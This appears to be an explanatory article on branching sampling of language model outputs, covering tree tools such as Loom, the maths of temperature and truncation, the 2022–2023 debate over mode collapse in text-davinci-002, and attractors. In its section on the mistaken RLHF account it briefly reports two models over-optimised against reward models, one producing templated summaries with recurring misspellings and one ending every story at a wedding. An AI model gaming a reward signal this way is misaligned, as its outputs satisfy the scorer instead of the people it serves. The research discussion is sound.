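# Branching sampling as a way to observe language model output distributions

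## Output distributions and how a tree of continuations samples them

Given a text, a language model computes how probable each possible next piece of text is. Chat products such as ChatGPT and Claude write a reply by repeatedly making random choices based on these probabilities, and the user sees only one result. Other random choices would have produced a different reply, which might differ only in wording, or also in its answer or the character who seems to be speaking. Branching sampling means drawing several continuations from the same point in a text, and possibly more from points within them, to compare them. It grew out of experiments in writing fiction with GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Its best-known tool is Loom, an editor that keeps the alternative continuations side by side in a tree.

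People who spent time with such trees reported that some models gave nearly the same answer on every branch, while others kept returning to one theme even after the user had rewritten the text, or presented a different character from one branch to the next. Most of these reports rest on screenshots and branches that somebody chose to show, whereas a separate academic literature measures the diversity of model outputs with statistics. How far the informal reports can be trusted depends first on what a branch is a sample of.

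A tree of continuations samples a language model's output distribution, the set of probabilities the model gives to all possible continuations of a given text under given sampling settings. Each branch is one continuation, kept alongside others that start from the same point.

### How a model produces one reply

Models read and write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a text, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. A sampling routine draws one token at random in proportion to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and passes the longer text back to the model. This repeats until the routine draws a token that marks the end of the reply or the text reaches a length limit. Apart from small numerical effects in the hardware, the same text always yields the same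 probabilities, and only the draw is random.

Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Multiversal views on language models*, built a whole picture of language models on this loop. Every draw could have gone otherwise, so the text on the screen is one path among all those the model could have followed, and they accordingly described the model as a generator of multiverses. The probability of any one path is the product of its steps:

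P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ | prompt) = P(x₁ | prompt) × P(x₂ | prompt, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | prompt, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Even a very predictable text has a tiny probability by this formula. A 100-token reply in which each token had a probability of 0.9 has a total probability of about 0.00003, so a second run would almost certainly produce a different string. Observers therefore usually compare branches by features such as the answer reached, the theme or the speaker, rather than by exact wording. The shares of sampled continuations that end in each kind of outcome make up the outcome distribution.

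Because the products shrink so fast, software usually reports log-probabilities, the natural logarithms of the token probabilities, which are added where probabilities would be multiplied. A log-probability of 0 means certainty, and each drop of 0.69 halves the probability. *First Cloth* (2026), a note on the first run of a branching tool named coloom, gives a small real example. The prompt was the opening of a sentence about a human and a machine sitting at a loom, and the model was a version of GPT-4 without any chat training. The most probable next token was "working", at −1.88, or about 15%, followed by "and" at 9%, "weaving" at 6%, "the" at 3.5% and "their" at 2.8%. These five add up to about 36%, so nearly two thirds of the probability lay on other tokens. One of the two branches began with "working" and became a romance. The other began with "as", at −3.78, or roughly 2.3%, and became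 a story about a boy whose loom grows into a computer.

Users can alter the probabilities before the draw. The most familiar setting is temperature, written T, which divides the scores. If zᵢ is the score of token i, its probability becomes

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

At T = 1 the model's probabilities are unchanged. Values below 1 sharpen the distribution and values above 1 flatten it, and as T approaches 0 the routine always takes the most probable token. Temperature raises the ratio between two tokens' probabilities to the power 1/T. In the coloom example, "working" was 6.7 times as probable as "as". It would have been about 45 times as probable at a temperature of 0.5, and only 2.6 times as probable at a temperature of 2.

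Top-p truncation keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, drops the rest, and rescales the remaining probabilities. (Top-k truncation instead keeps a fixed number of tokens, k.) Truncation is meant to remove the long tail of senseless tokens, since a single one can spoil everything after it because the model has to continue from the text already there. But truncation also prevents some continuations from ever appearing, however many samples are drawn.

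Entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, measures how spread out a distribution is. It is zero when one outcome is certain and largest when all outcomes are equally probable. The entropy of the next token may differ greatly from the entropy of the kinds of reply, because replies can vary widely in wording and still give the same answer. The exponential of the average entropy per token, called the branching factor, can serve as an effective number of next tokens.

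What the probabilities describe depends on how the model was trained. A base model is trained only to predict text, using a very large collection of documents. A question typed into a base model is the opening of some document, and the continuation may be an answer, a list of further questions or a change of subject. *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), an essay from the AI safety company Conjecture, attributes this variety to what the prompt leaves open. A short prompt does not specify who is writing, where, or what has already happened, so each sample fills in a different past along with a different future.

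A post-trained model is a base model trained further to follow instructions or to satisfy human raters. Those trained to follow instructions are called "instruction-tuned." Nearly all chat products run on post-trained models. Base and post-trained models use the same sampling loop, but post-training changes the probabilities, so the two models have different output distributions for the same prompt.

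### One reply against ten

Suppose a user describes a character in a story and asks whether the character should leave home. Of the model's possible replies, weighted by probability, 70% advise leaving, 20% advise staying, and 10% decline to choose.

A single chat reply will probably advise leaving, but it shows the user little more than that such a reply is possible. The user could easily get the same reply from a model that advises leaving every time or from one that does so a third of the time. Users who accurately describe what they saw can also give conflicting reports, because one in ten gets the reply that declines to choose and may well say that the model refuses to give advice on the matter.

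Ten parallel replies show more of the distribution, but often not all of it. The expected split is seven, two and one, but exactly that split occurs in only about 12% of batches. All three kinds of reply appear in 57% of batches. In 35%, no reply declines to choose, and in about 3%, all ten advise leaving, which makes the model look completely settled. Ten replies will usually show that the model has more than one answer, but whether the rarest one appears depends on luck and sample size.

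The shares also depend on the sampling settings, so a report that a model "always" gives some answer means little without them. Suppose one early token decides which kind of reply follows, with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. At a temperature of 0.5, the shares become roughly 91, 7 and 2%, and the entropy of the outcome distribution falls from 0.80 to 0.35. (Three equally common kinds would give 1.10.) At a temperature of 2, the shares are 52, 28 and 20%. With top-p at 0.9 and the temperature back at 1, the first two kinds make up the required 90%, so their shares become 78 and 22% and the third kind never appears. In real replies, a single token seldom decides the kind of reply. Temperature then acts on every step, and its effect on the final shares has no such simple formula.

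### Independent samples, restarts and curated trees

People use the word "branching" for procedures that sample different things. The simplest is to send the same prompt many times and sample each reply independently from the start. Each reply is a draw from the output distribution for that prompt, so the share of replies with each outcome directly estimates that outcome's probability. Conjecture did this with the question "Are bugs real?" and listed alternative completions beside the original.

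In a restart, the observer cuts a reply at some point, keeps the text before the cut, and samples several new endings. Conjecture also did this with a piece of fiction, branching again from a slightly later point in the story. Restarts can show where in a text the outcome became fixed, and they let the observer change a word at the cut and see what follows. However, they sample from a narrower distribution, conditioned on the kept text.

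The difference can be large. In the example of the character who may leave home, suppose that a quarter of all replies open with the word "Well". Of those replies, 10% advise leaving, 60% advise staying and 30% decline to choose; among the rest, the figures are about 90, 7 and 3%. The overall shares are still 70, 20 and 10%, but an observer who restarts only from a reply that opens with "Well" will mostly see advice to stay. To recover the overall shares, the observer has to weight the results for each opening by the probability of that opening and add up the weighted results, which few informal reports do.

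In a curated tree, the user draws several continuations, reads them, deletes some, continues from a favourite, and repeats the process at the new end of the text. This is in effect rejection sampling by hand. Each step continues from text the user chose, so the finished tree reflects the user's taste as well as the model's probabilities.

Curation can lead to text that independent sampling would almost never produce. If the user likes only one continuation in five at each of ten steps, an unattended run would satisfy the user at every step about once in ten million attempts. A curated tree is therefore useful for finding out what a model can produce, but it is poor evidence of what the model usually produces unless the user has also kept the discarded branches.

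### Loom and later tools

According to *Preface to Simulacra and Simulators*, the pseudonymous researcher janus first used GPT-3 through the text game AI Dungeon and built Loom after getting direct access to the model. Reynolds and McDonell described an interface of this type in 2021, along with what they had learned from writing with it. They also considered how a program should decide where to branch. Creating a fixed number of branches at fixed intervals wastes effort where one next token is very likely and explores too little where many are plausible. Their adaptive method bases the number of branches at each point on cumulative probability, so the tree branches more where more tokens are plausible.

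The public code is in socketteer's *loom*, an experimental editor for GPT-3. Each node of the tree holds a stretch of text. The user can generate N children of a node, and can edit a node, attach it to a different parent, or delete it with everything below it. Keyboard commands also let the user replace a single token with one of the model's alternatives at that position. The program saves the whole tree as a file, so researchers can count the branches later.

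The same program can draw a block multiverse plot, in which the height of a block represents the probability of a token sequence. Conjecture used these plots to compare models. Suppose the first token is "The" with probability 0.6, and "cat" follows it with probability 0.5. The block for "The" takes up 60% of the plot's height, and the block for "The cat" takes up 30%, since 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. If the model puts most of its probability on one continuation, the plot shows a thick band running far to the right, while if the probability is spread over many, the plot splits into thin blocks after a token or two. Clicking on a block "renormalizes" the plot by expanding that block to the full height and scaling everything after it in proportion. After a click on "The", the block for "cat" would fill half the plot. The zoomed view shows the conditional distribution that a restart from that point would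 sample.

A block multiverse plot uses the computed probabilities, so its heights have no sampling error, but it cannot go very deep. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are 125 trillion possible sequences of length three, so any such plot leaves out nearly all of them, on the assumption that they have little total probability. Vitaliya, in *Vitaliya's Shortform*, proposes tracking how much probability a tree leaves out. If the explored part of a tree gives 68% to one kind of reply and the unexplored part holds 5% of all probability, the true share of that kind must lie between 68% and 73%. Vitaliya also notes that such a tree can be reweighted for a different temperature without querying the model again. Raising the temperature moves probability towards unexpanded branches, which widens this range.

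*Cyborgism*, an essay by Nicholas Kees and janus on using base models to aid human thought, describes what Loom is for. According to the essay, a prompt determines how likely each possible continuation is, and a user who grows a tree in Loom gets a "sparse sampling" of that conditional distribution. This lets users steer the text by pruning branches that go wrong, and it gives them an intuition for how the model behaves.

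"Sparse" is accurate, since a tree of fifty branches covers almost none of what the model could write. "Sampling" is fully accurate only for branches that nobody has pruned. The essay's two benefits therefore conflict somewhat, because the more a user steers, the less the surviving text resembles what the model would have written alone. An experienced user can still learn a good deal from the discarded branches, which readers of the finished text never see.

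Participants in the 2023 AI Safety Camp, a research training programme, used these tools with a GPT-3 base model. They usually kept the temperature between 0.5 and just above 1.0, since lower values tended to cause repetition and output above 1.5 was gibberish for most purposes. They drew five to ten continuations near the root of a tree, where they wanted variety, and fewer than three a few levels down. When a promising line got stuck, they raised the temperature or the number of continuations again. With the chat version of GPT-4, users found it useful to raise the temperature to about 1.2 or 1.3 because its branches were so alike at lower settings.

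Reading time and expense also shaped these habits. Five branches at every node make 625 leaves after four levels, and someone has to read them. Each request also fed the entire text back into the model, so many short continuations in series cost far more than a few long ones. These settings are for writing and exploring. A person who wanted to estimate shares would instead use one temperature throughout and take as many samples from a single point as the budget allows.

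Newer tools show the probabilities themselves. *logitloom* (vgel, 2025) is a browser program that expands a tree token by token. The user sets how many tokens deep the tree should go, how many children each node may have, and a top-p threshold beyond which the program ignores further candidates. vgel advises a lower threshold for base models, whose trees otherwise spread too fast. Clicking on any token, including one the model did not choose, expands the tree from there. Coloom, from June 2026, works with longer stretches of text, as Loom does. It exports each tree with the log-probability of every token, the alternatives at each position, and a record of whether a human or a model wrote each node.

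### What access each procedure needs

Independent samples require the least from an interface, since anyone can open ten new chats and paste in the same question. However, a chat product may add hidden instructions or notes from earlier conversations to the text that the model continues. The programming interfaces (APIs) that companies sell to developers give more control over the input, and developers can still repeat the same request as many times as they are willing to pay for.

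Newer Claude models give developers less control over sampling settings. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* instructs developers to omit temperature, top-p and top-k. For the preceding model, according to AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1*, temperature must be 1.0 or unset, top-p must be 0.99 or unset, and top-k must be unset. A request cannot set both temperature and top-p. Anthropic's *Migration guide* confirms that Claude Opus 5 already had similar restrictions. The older Claude Sonnet 4.6 still accepted other values in November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026).

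This is a limited loss for an observer of output distributions, because temperature 1, the setting at which samples follow the model's own probabilities, is still available. The observer can no longer compare temperatures, which was an easy way to check whether a repeated answer was an artefact of a low setting.

Block multiverse plots and tools like logitloom need log-probabilities, which OpenAI's Responses API can return with the text. As of October 2026, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers could request log-probabilities or set temperature and top-p only with reasoning effort set to "none", which makes the model answer without reasoning first. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol lack this setting, unlike GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, so developers could not change their temperature or read their token probabilities. OpenAI is due to shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which date from before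 reasoning became standard, on 14 January 2027, under a schedule it published in November.

Reasoning complicates the idea of a branch. Claude Fable 5.2 always has its reasoning switched on, so it may reason before it replies, and the reply then depends on that reasoning. Two replies to the same prompt can therefore differ because their reasoning diverged before the first visible word. Ten replies are still ten fair draws from the distribution of replies users receive. But the probability of a visible reply is a sum over all the reasoning that could have led to it, and log-probabilities for the visible tokens would only give their probability after the particular reasoning that preceded them.

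Restarting a reply partway through requires an interface that can continue a partial reply. Developers call this prefill. The request contains the first words of the model's answer, and the model continues from there. Claude Fable 5.2 returns an error for prefilled requests, and Anthropic recommends using instructions in the system prompt (the standing directions at the head of a conversation) instead. Those may work for a developer who wants replies in a certain format, but not for an observer who wants to restart a reply. A model told to begin with "Well" is continuing a different text from a model whose reply happened to begin that way, so the endings come from a different distribution.

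A developer can still branch a tree between the turns of a conversation by sampling the next reply several times or by following one history with several different messages. Editing an earlier turn is harder. By default, Claude Fable 5.2 rejects a request that includes reasoning from after the edited message in the conversation, so the developer must drop that reasoning and let the model continue without it.

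vgel's logitloom shows what the fullest kind of access looks like. To expand a token that a chat model did not choose, it needs prefill and log-probabilities from the same interface. In May 2025 vgel recommended DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model whose own API offered both, and warned against the same company's reasoning model R1, whose API did not supply log-probabilities.

Base models are now largely unavailable through commercial APIs. OpenAI used to serve them through its Completions API, which continues any text it receives, so restarting from a partial continuation is as easy as drawing the first sample. In *GPT-4 API general availability*, OpenAI called this API "legacy", said it had no plans to release new models through it, and set 4 January 2024 as the shutdown date for some older models. These included davinci and text-davinci-002, the base model and the post-trained model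 that Conjecture had compared, so nobody outside OpenAI can now rerun those comparisons through the public API.

OpenAI's *Deprecations* listed 28 September 2026 as the shutdown date for their successors, davinci-002 and babbage-002. The GPT-4 base model in the coloom example was never on general sale, but OpenAI gave a limited group of researchers access to it.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are the main alternative. In 2025 vgel pointed users to a hosted copy of the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta. socketteer's instructions for Loom cover running the much smaller Llama 3 8B on one's own computer. All three procedures work on a local machine, where the user can set any temperature, read the probability of every token and restart from any point. The model also stays available as long as the user keeps the file, so another person with the same file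 and settings can repeat the experiment.

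## Low diversity in the instruction-tuned GPT-3 model text-davinci-002

In November 2022 janus, then working at Conjecture, published *Mysteries of mode collapse*, an essay about text-davinci-002, a model OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. The model kept producing nearly the same text on every branch, while the base model davinci, the original GPT-3, gave far more varied continuations of the same prompts. janus called this lack of variety mode collapse, a term borrowed from work on generative adversarial networks, a type of image generator that often produces only a few kinds of picture. In a language model, mode collapse means that outputs concentrate on a few answers or patterns when many would be acceptable.

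janus gave both models the same prompt through OpenAI's API, drew several completions from each and showed them side by side. The interface, as Conjecture's copy of the essay explains, also coloured each token by its probability, from red for the least likely to green for the most likely. So readers could see that the completions agreed, and also how little chance there had been of anything else. A few matching samples might be luck, but a long run of tokens at 99% can't be, because the model computes those figures directly.

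### Near-identical answers and a story that kept ending early

The first example was a silly question, "are bugs real?" At temperature 1, text-davinci-002 gave very similar replies, saying roughly that there is no one definitive answer, and most tokens had extremely high probabilities, often above 99%. Replies to "Are AIs real?" and many similar questions followed almost exactly the same template. A block multiverse plot for a similar prompt also showed little variety, with the model more than 50% likely to follow a first line break with more blank space and the words "There is no".

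Readers who tried the question found that the evasive template appeared less often than the essay suggested. One typed only the bare question and found that the reply began with "Yes" with 38% probability, "There" with 36%, and "B", the start of "Bugs are real", with 12%. Only "There" led to the template, and even then the reply usually went on to allow that bugs are real in some sense. A second reader, who had expected from the essay that the template would appear about 90% of the time, got the same result. Adding a request to answer "clearly and concisely" raised the probability of a straightforward answer above 95%. The first reader still agreed that the model's entropy was extremely low, since each opening led to almost one fixed text.

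janus's first guess at a cause was overfitting. OpenAI's training examples might have taught the model to answer controversial questions in a way that offends nobody, and a question about whether bugs are real looks a little like a controversial question. A second example made this guess seem too narrow. It was a greentext, a short story in the style of the forum 4chan, told in clipped lines by an anonymous narrator. The narrator was a lawyer hired by LaMDA, the Google chatbot that the engineer Blake Lemoine had publicly called sentient. On nearly every branch the narrator simply left, just as the story was getting started. When janus restarted the story from a slightly later point, the endings were essentially the same. The Google employee in the story was usually "disappointed" or "relieved", and once "crestfallen".

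OpenAI's instruction data probably contained few greentexts about chatbots demanding lawyers, so the model is unlikely to have learned this ending from them. janus inferred that the loss of variety had spread to kinds of text that the training did not cover. That inference is reasonable, though the wording of the prompt mattered here too. A reader got decent greentexts at temperature 1 by asking for a long one, and a request for "a fanciful ending" worked about as well even at temperature 0.2.

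### Favourite random numbers

The number test is easier to judge because the correct distribution is known: each of the 101 integers should have a probability of about 1%. The prompt asked for a random integer between 0 and 100 and supplied the start of the answer, "Ok, the integer is". davinci came fairly close to the correct distribution, though 42 was slightly more likely. text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. Ian McKenzie, who ran some of these experiments, plotted the probabilities of all the integers for both models, and the two models' rankings appeared unrelated.

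Conjecture then varied the prompt. Small changes of wording usually left the top choice of text-davinci-002 in place, while an entirely different prompt often changed it. The top choice was usually 97, 33 or 42, with a probability of roughly 10% to 70%, so the degree of collapse varied widely. If the top choice had 10% and the other hundred integers shared the rest equally, the entropy would be 4.47, and its exponential, the effective number of choices, would be about 87. With a top choice at 70%, the same calculation gives an entropy of 1.99 and about 7 effective choices. The true effective numbers were lower because the other integers did not share the rest equally.

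janus saw a possible flaw in the test. The prompt doesn't specify how the speaker chose the number, and people asked for a random number are themselves biased, so a model that predicts human text accurately should be biased too. To rule this out, janus tried prompts in which the speaker only reports the roll of a fair die. davinci and text-davinci-002 again differed, and text-davinci-002 now favoured the highest number. A reader who repeated a six-sided version found that it gave the token "6" more than 73%, where a fair die would give 17%. Human bias in choosing numbers can't explain that.

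One prompt, written to look like a Python interpreter session, made the integers from text-davinci-002 more evenly distributed than those from davinci. The same code was much less effective inside a chat. The model could still produce a fairly even distribution, but whether it did depended on what kind of document the prompt appeared to be.

janus found collapse very likely after questions and instructions, the formats that the training had probably used most. Collapse was also common when the model could repeat or lightly adapt part of the prompt. For example, text-davinci-002 copied a summary almost word for word. Some prompts produced no collapse. Riley Goodside, known for experiments with prompts, had asked GPT-3 to describe the shapes of letters and received rearrangements of the same few rectangles and lines. janus suspected that the model was text-davinci-002, and got fairly accurate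 descriptions from it by first showing it examples that described each letter in a different way. The greentext did not fit these patterns, since it resembled neither an instruction nor anything the model could copy.

davinci was not quite the right model to compare with. In a footnote janus judged that OpenAI had more likely built text-davinci-002 on a newer base model called code-davinci-002. For the number test this seems to matter little, because the predictions of code-davinci-002 were typically very similar to davinci's and equally unrelated to those of text-davinci-002. With the Python prompt it did better than either.

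### Why a higher temperature did not restore the variety

Some people told janus that the model's low diversity sounded like an ordinary drop in temperature. If it were, a user could undo it by raising the temperature. Conjecture tried this on the bugs question. At temperature 1.4, the replies hardly changed. At 1.9, they quickly became incoherent, but up to the first nonsensical token they still stayed close to the answer that nothing universal can be said.

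A small calculation with invented figures shows how this can happen. Suppose that at some point in a reply the top token has a probability of 0.99 and two sensible alternatives have 0.009 and 0.001. At T = 1.4 the sampler raises each probability to the power 1/1.4, or about 0.714, before rescaling:

0.99^0.714 ≈ 0.993

0.009^0.714 ≈ 0.035

0.001^0.714 ≈ 0.007

The sum is about 1.035, so the top token's new probability is 0.993 / 1.035, or about 0.96. A real vocabulary also contains thousands of tokens that would make no sense at this point. If 10,000 of them share a further 0.00001 of the probability equally, the probabilities change as follows.

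| Temperature | Top token | First alternative | Second alternative | All nonsense tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0.9% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 1.4 | 95.6% | 3.3% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| 1.9 | 77.2% | 6.5% | 2.0% | 14.2% |

At a temperature of 1.9, nonsense is more probable than both sensible alternatives combined. Raising the temperature increases the weight of rarer tokens by a larger factor, and there are very many rare tokens. In a reply of 50 tokens, each drawn from a distribution like this one, the chance of avoiding nonsense would be about 84% at 1.4 and about 0.05% at 1.9.

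The two trials also suggest that the training did more than sharpen the base model's distribution. If the scores in text-davinci-002 were the base model's scores multiplied by a number k, sampling from text-davinci-002 at temperature T would be the same as sampling from the base model at T / k. The AI Safety Camp participants, who worked with a GPT-3 base model, found its output mostly gibberish above 1.5. For text-davinci-002 to produce gibberish at 1.9, k would have to be less than about 1.27. But then text-davinci-002 at 1.4 would match the base model at 1.1 or higher, so its replies should have been at least as varied as the base model's usual ones, and they were much less varied. The argument is rough, since it relies on one question and on users' impressions of where gibberish begins, but the mismatch is large.

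janus considered a more selective repair, which was to remove or weaken any extremely likely token and rescale the others. The top alternatives in the lists were mostly reasonable words, even where their probabilities had shrunk to almost nothing, so there was something to recover. The trouble is that some tokens ought to be nearly certain. The second half of a long word is one case, and lowering its probability only produces misspellings. A program would have to know which certainties were justified, and the probabilities alone don't supply that. janus also changed words inside the replies and found that many returned to the same ending, which seemed a further reason to think that more than temperature was involved.

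### Whether a single answer was the aim

Paul Christiano, a researcher who had worked on this kind of training at OpenAI, pointed out in a comment that some of the concentration may be intended. Suppose a user asks whether a claim is true, and the model gives it a probability of 80%. A model that samples from plausible texts will answer "Yes" 80% of the time and "No" 20% of the time. OpenAI would rather have a model that always answers "Probably". That model is plainly the better assistant, although its output distribution has zero entropy. People who used base models for practical work already lowered the temperature for similar reasons.

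Christiano did not think text-davinci-002 was good enough to behave this way. He expected it to answer "Yes" every time, which hides the uncertainty that repeated sampling from a base model would reveal. He also named cases where users do want variety, such as choosing a favourite from several completions or taking a majority vote over several attempts at a problem.

Christiano explained the random numbers by the way reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) scores a reply. A second model, the reward model, learns from human ratings to score each completion, and the language model is then adjusted to get higher scores. The score depends only on the prompt and that one completion, not on what the model would have written on other occasions. If every integer scores 1 except 97, which for some trivial reason scores 1.01, then a model that always answers 97 averages 1.01, while a model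 that chooses every integer equally often averages 1.0001. If all the integers score the same, both models get the same average, so the scoring doesn't favour randomness in either case. He thought that training could still eventually produce a sensible random strategy, but that it might take orders of magnitude more ratings.

The defence works well for factual questions, where most users want the best answer. It is less convincing for the greentext, since nobody asking for a story is better served by a narrator who walks out of it each time. Christiano suggested that fine-tuning might mostly teach a model to give its most probable answer wherever it can, and that this behaviour would carry over to unfamiliar prompts much as multiplying all the scores would. He added that the real change must be slightly more sophisticated, since the model avoided some of the faults of a base model at temperature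 0.

### The mistaken account of the training

The essay's original title was "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF", and much of the early discussion was based on the false assumption that OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF.

The confusion is understandable because OpenAI used the name InstructGPT both for the models in its paper *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) and for the models it sold through its API. The paper describes RLHF in three steps. First, people write example answers, and OpenAI fine-tunes GPT-3 on them. Next, people compare pairs of outputs, and OpenAI trains the reward model on their choices. Last, an algorithm called PPO adjusts the language model to raise its scores from the reward model. But according to a footnote in OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the API models used a "similar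 but slightly different training method" with the same human feedback data.

janus learned of the error from several sources and published a correction, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, on 19 November 2022. It contains an unusually frank account of how the mistake survived. RLHF seemed a satisfying explanation for a model that was so sure of such specific outcomes. janus had also spent months talking to dozens of people about odd behaviour "due to RLHF", and none of them had objected. Whether OpenAI was to blame remained in dispute. In *OpenAI lied about SFT vs RLHF*, a forum thread from 2025, one participant accused the company of lying, or at least of being extremely misleading, for ten months of 2022. Another replied that the documentation was easy to misread but contained no explicit lie, and that individual OpenAI researchers had tried to clear the matter up.

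OpenAI gave the actual method in a "Model index for researchers", which it has since withdrawn. *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) preserves the relevant entries. OpenAI called the method FeedME, and it consisted of supervised fine-tuning on two kinds of text: demonstrations written by people, and model outputs to which human labelers had given the top score of 7 out of 7. The next model, text-davinci-003, was the one that OpenAI trained with PPO against a reward model. The data-labelling company Scale AI drew the same contrast when the newer model came out, in *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?*

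FeedME trains the model to imitate a fixed collection of text, whereas RLHF repeatedly scores the model's own outputs and adjusts the model based on those scores. As a commenter on *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* observed, RLHF seems more likely to narrow the range of a model's outputs, because each adjustment affects what the model will write and learn from next.

In this case, though, the two methods are hard to separate. When another commenter asked which models wrote the top-rated outputs, Jan Leike of OpenAI answered that the outputs came from a mix of previously trained models, with probably very few samples from base models. He did not specify how OpenAI had trained those earlier models. If some were RLHF models with fixed habits, fine-tuning could have copied those habits into text-davinci-002, making RLHF indirectly responsible. Christiano's argument about random numbers may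 also apply. Labelers judge each output on its own, so selecting the outputs rated 7 out of 7 does not favor a varied collection.

Even after the correction, it remains true that text-davinci-002 gave near-identical answers to some prompts and favoured certain numbers, and that raising the temperature did not fix this. But these observations no longer support the claim that RLHF causes mode collapse. Two other examples in the essay still do, because their models were trained against reward models. One was an OpenAI summariser whose outputs all followed a single template, with recurring misspellings, and the other was a model whose stories always arrived at a wedding party. OpenAI had trained both models much too far towards high scores, the summariser as a deliberate experiment and the other by accident, so the two examples show what excessive RLHF can do but are weaker evidence about models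 that OpenAI chose to release.

### The attempt to repeat the results in 2023

The release of text-davinci-003, an RLHF model available through the same API, made a better test possible. In March 2023 another post from Conjecture, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, compared it with text-davinci-002 and a base model. On janus's original number prompt, text-davinci-002 again favoured 97, but text-davinci-003 did not. The author then measured the entropy of the next token on four prompts, two from the original essay and two new ones that imitated a Python session and a command line. The base model did not have consistently higher entropy than the other two.

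The comparison has weaknesses, some of which the author acknowledged. The API returned probabilities for only the most likely tokens, so each entropy value was uncertain. The two new prompts were unlikely to reveal a collapse because they resembled computer sessions, and janus had already found that a Python session was the one format in which text-davinci-002 gave a flat spread. On the two original prompts, the author concluded that fine-tuning appeared to have narrowed the model's distribution.

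The author first used davinci as the base model, and on one prompt it had by far the lowest entropy of the three models. Commenters objected that both newer models came from code-davinci-002, and the author redrew the number graphs with that as the base model. The base model then no longer stood out as the lowest on any prompt, but there was still no general pattern.

The greentext test, however, still used davinci. The author gave it the beginning of janus's story, up to a line in which the narrator insists that machines are not people and have no rights, and sampled ten completions at a temperature of 0.3. The narrator left in six of them, three fell into endless repetition, and one did neither. So a model with no post-training can produce an early exit. Part of janus's surprise came from misjudging what this particular story makes likely, since leaving is a natural thing to do after such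 a hostile exchange.

But the test ran at temperature 0.3, where a token that is twice as probable as its rival at temperature 1 becomes about ten times as probable. A mild tendency in davinci would therefore look like a fixed one. To judge whether text-davinci-002 was unusual, we would need to know how often davinci ends the story this way at temperature 1, which we can't determine from the six exits.

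The post also gave a reason why RLHF might preserve variety better than fine-tuning. RLHF usually includes a penalty based on KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, and this penalty keeps the trained model near the base model. If the divergence is small, the two models' entropies must also be close. The author sketched a proof in a footnote but warned that the bound might be too loose to matter in practice. In the comments, the author weakened this argument by citing an Anthropic paper that mentioned in passing that the penalty may be irrelevant. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer who had experimented with GPT-3 poetry since its early days, recalled that OpenAI had also kept training its models on some of their original data, with a similar restraining effect. OpenAI describes doing this for InstructGPT to protect performance on academic tests, and found it more effective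 there than a stronger KL penalty.

The post did not settle what had narrowed text-davinci-002's output. janus had suspected that the cause was text written by RLHF models among its training samples. The author thought the results from text-davinci-003 counted against this, because that model was trained with RLHF and did not collapse. This inference is weak because text-davinci-003 appeared after text-davinci-002 and cannot have written its training samples, and the older models that did write them may have been quite different. After finishing the post, the author added a note on OpenAI's newly published GPT-4 report, which showed an RLHF model with lower entropy and poorer calibration, meaning that its probabilities matched its accuracy less well. The post concluded that the phenomenon is less clear-cut than many readers believed, and that nobody had given a strong argument that RLHF should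 cause more of it than fine-tuning.

Gwern was unconvinced, and thought janus might be right about the phenomenon while some of the examples were coincidence. Gwern wrote that anyone who generated more than a few poems with text-davinci-003 or ChatGPT noticed how hard it was to get anything but cheerful rhymes. Gwern had just spent an evening generating waka, a Japanese form of short verse, and got no usable poems from text-davinci-003, while text-davinci-002 easily varied its topics and even switched forms. Gwern therefore ranked davinci as the most diverse, text-davinci-002 next and text-davinci-003 last, which reverses the order of the two newer models in the number test.

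Both observations could be correct, since the wedding-party model might have had high entropy at each token and still ended every story the same way. Gwern compared this to a chess grandmaster who, against a mediocre opponent, has many good moves at every turn and wins with any of them. Suppose a story has ten points at which the model picks between four equally likely events. This gives more than a million possible stories, and the entropy at each of those points is the maximum for four options. If all the stories end at a wedding, the entropy of the ending is still zero. Gwern suggested measuring longer stretches of text, or comparing whole samples by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes to represent a text's meaning.

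The author replied that they had not meant to call janus's results wrong, and agreed that the phenomenon was hard to measure. They had already tried OpenAI's embeddings on the completions, but found that texts that read alike had embeddings that were far apart, and gave up on the method.

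## Attractors and the test of changing the text

A model that has many options at every step can still finish in the same place each time, as Gwern's comparison with a chess grandmaster suggests. In Conjecture's essay, janus calls such a place an attractor, meaning a state that generated text reliably reaches even after someone has changed the starting text. The term comes from dynamical systems. A marble in a bowl comes to rest at the bottom wherever it starts, and mathematicians call the set of starting points that lead to one resting place its basin.

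The marble reaches the bottom every time, but a language model draws its tokens at random, so a claim that text has an attractor has to be about probabilities. After a change to the text, a large share of branches should still arrive at the same content within a stated length.

### How the test works

The observer first samples a batch of continuations and writes down what counts as the recurring content. The observer then edits one continuation to lead away from that content, deletes everything after the edit, and samples perhaps twenty new endings from there, measuring the share that return to the recurring content. A careful observer repeats this with different edits at different points, and gives the same edited text to another model for comparison.

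A high share in the first batch doesn't show what the share will be after the edit. Suppose two models write stories in which each paragraph is either about the sea or about something else. With model A, a story has a 1% chance per paragraph of switching in either direction. With model B, a story about the sea has a 5% chance per paragraph of leaving it, and a story about something else has a 50% chance of turning to it. If the opening is about the sea, 91% of the stories from either model are about the sea ten paragraphs later. If the observer changes the opening to be about a bakery, 9% of model A's stories are about the sea ten paragraphs later, compared with 91% of model B's. Only model B has an attractor, because model A mostly continues whatever it is given.

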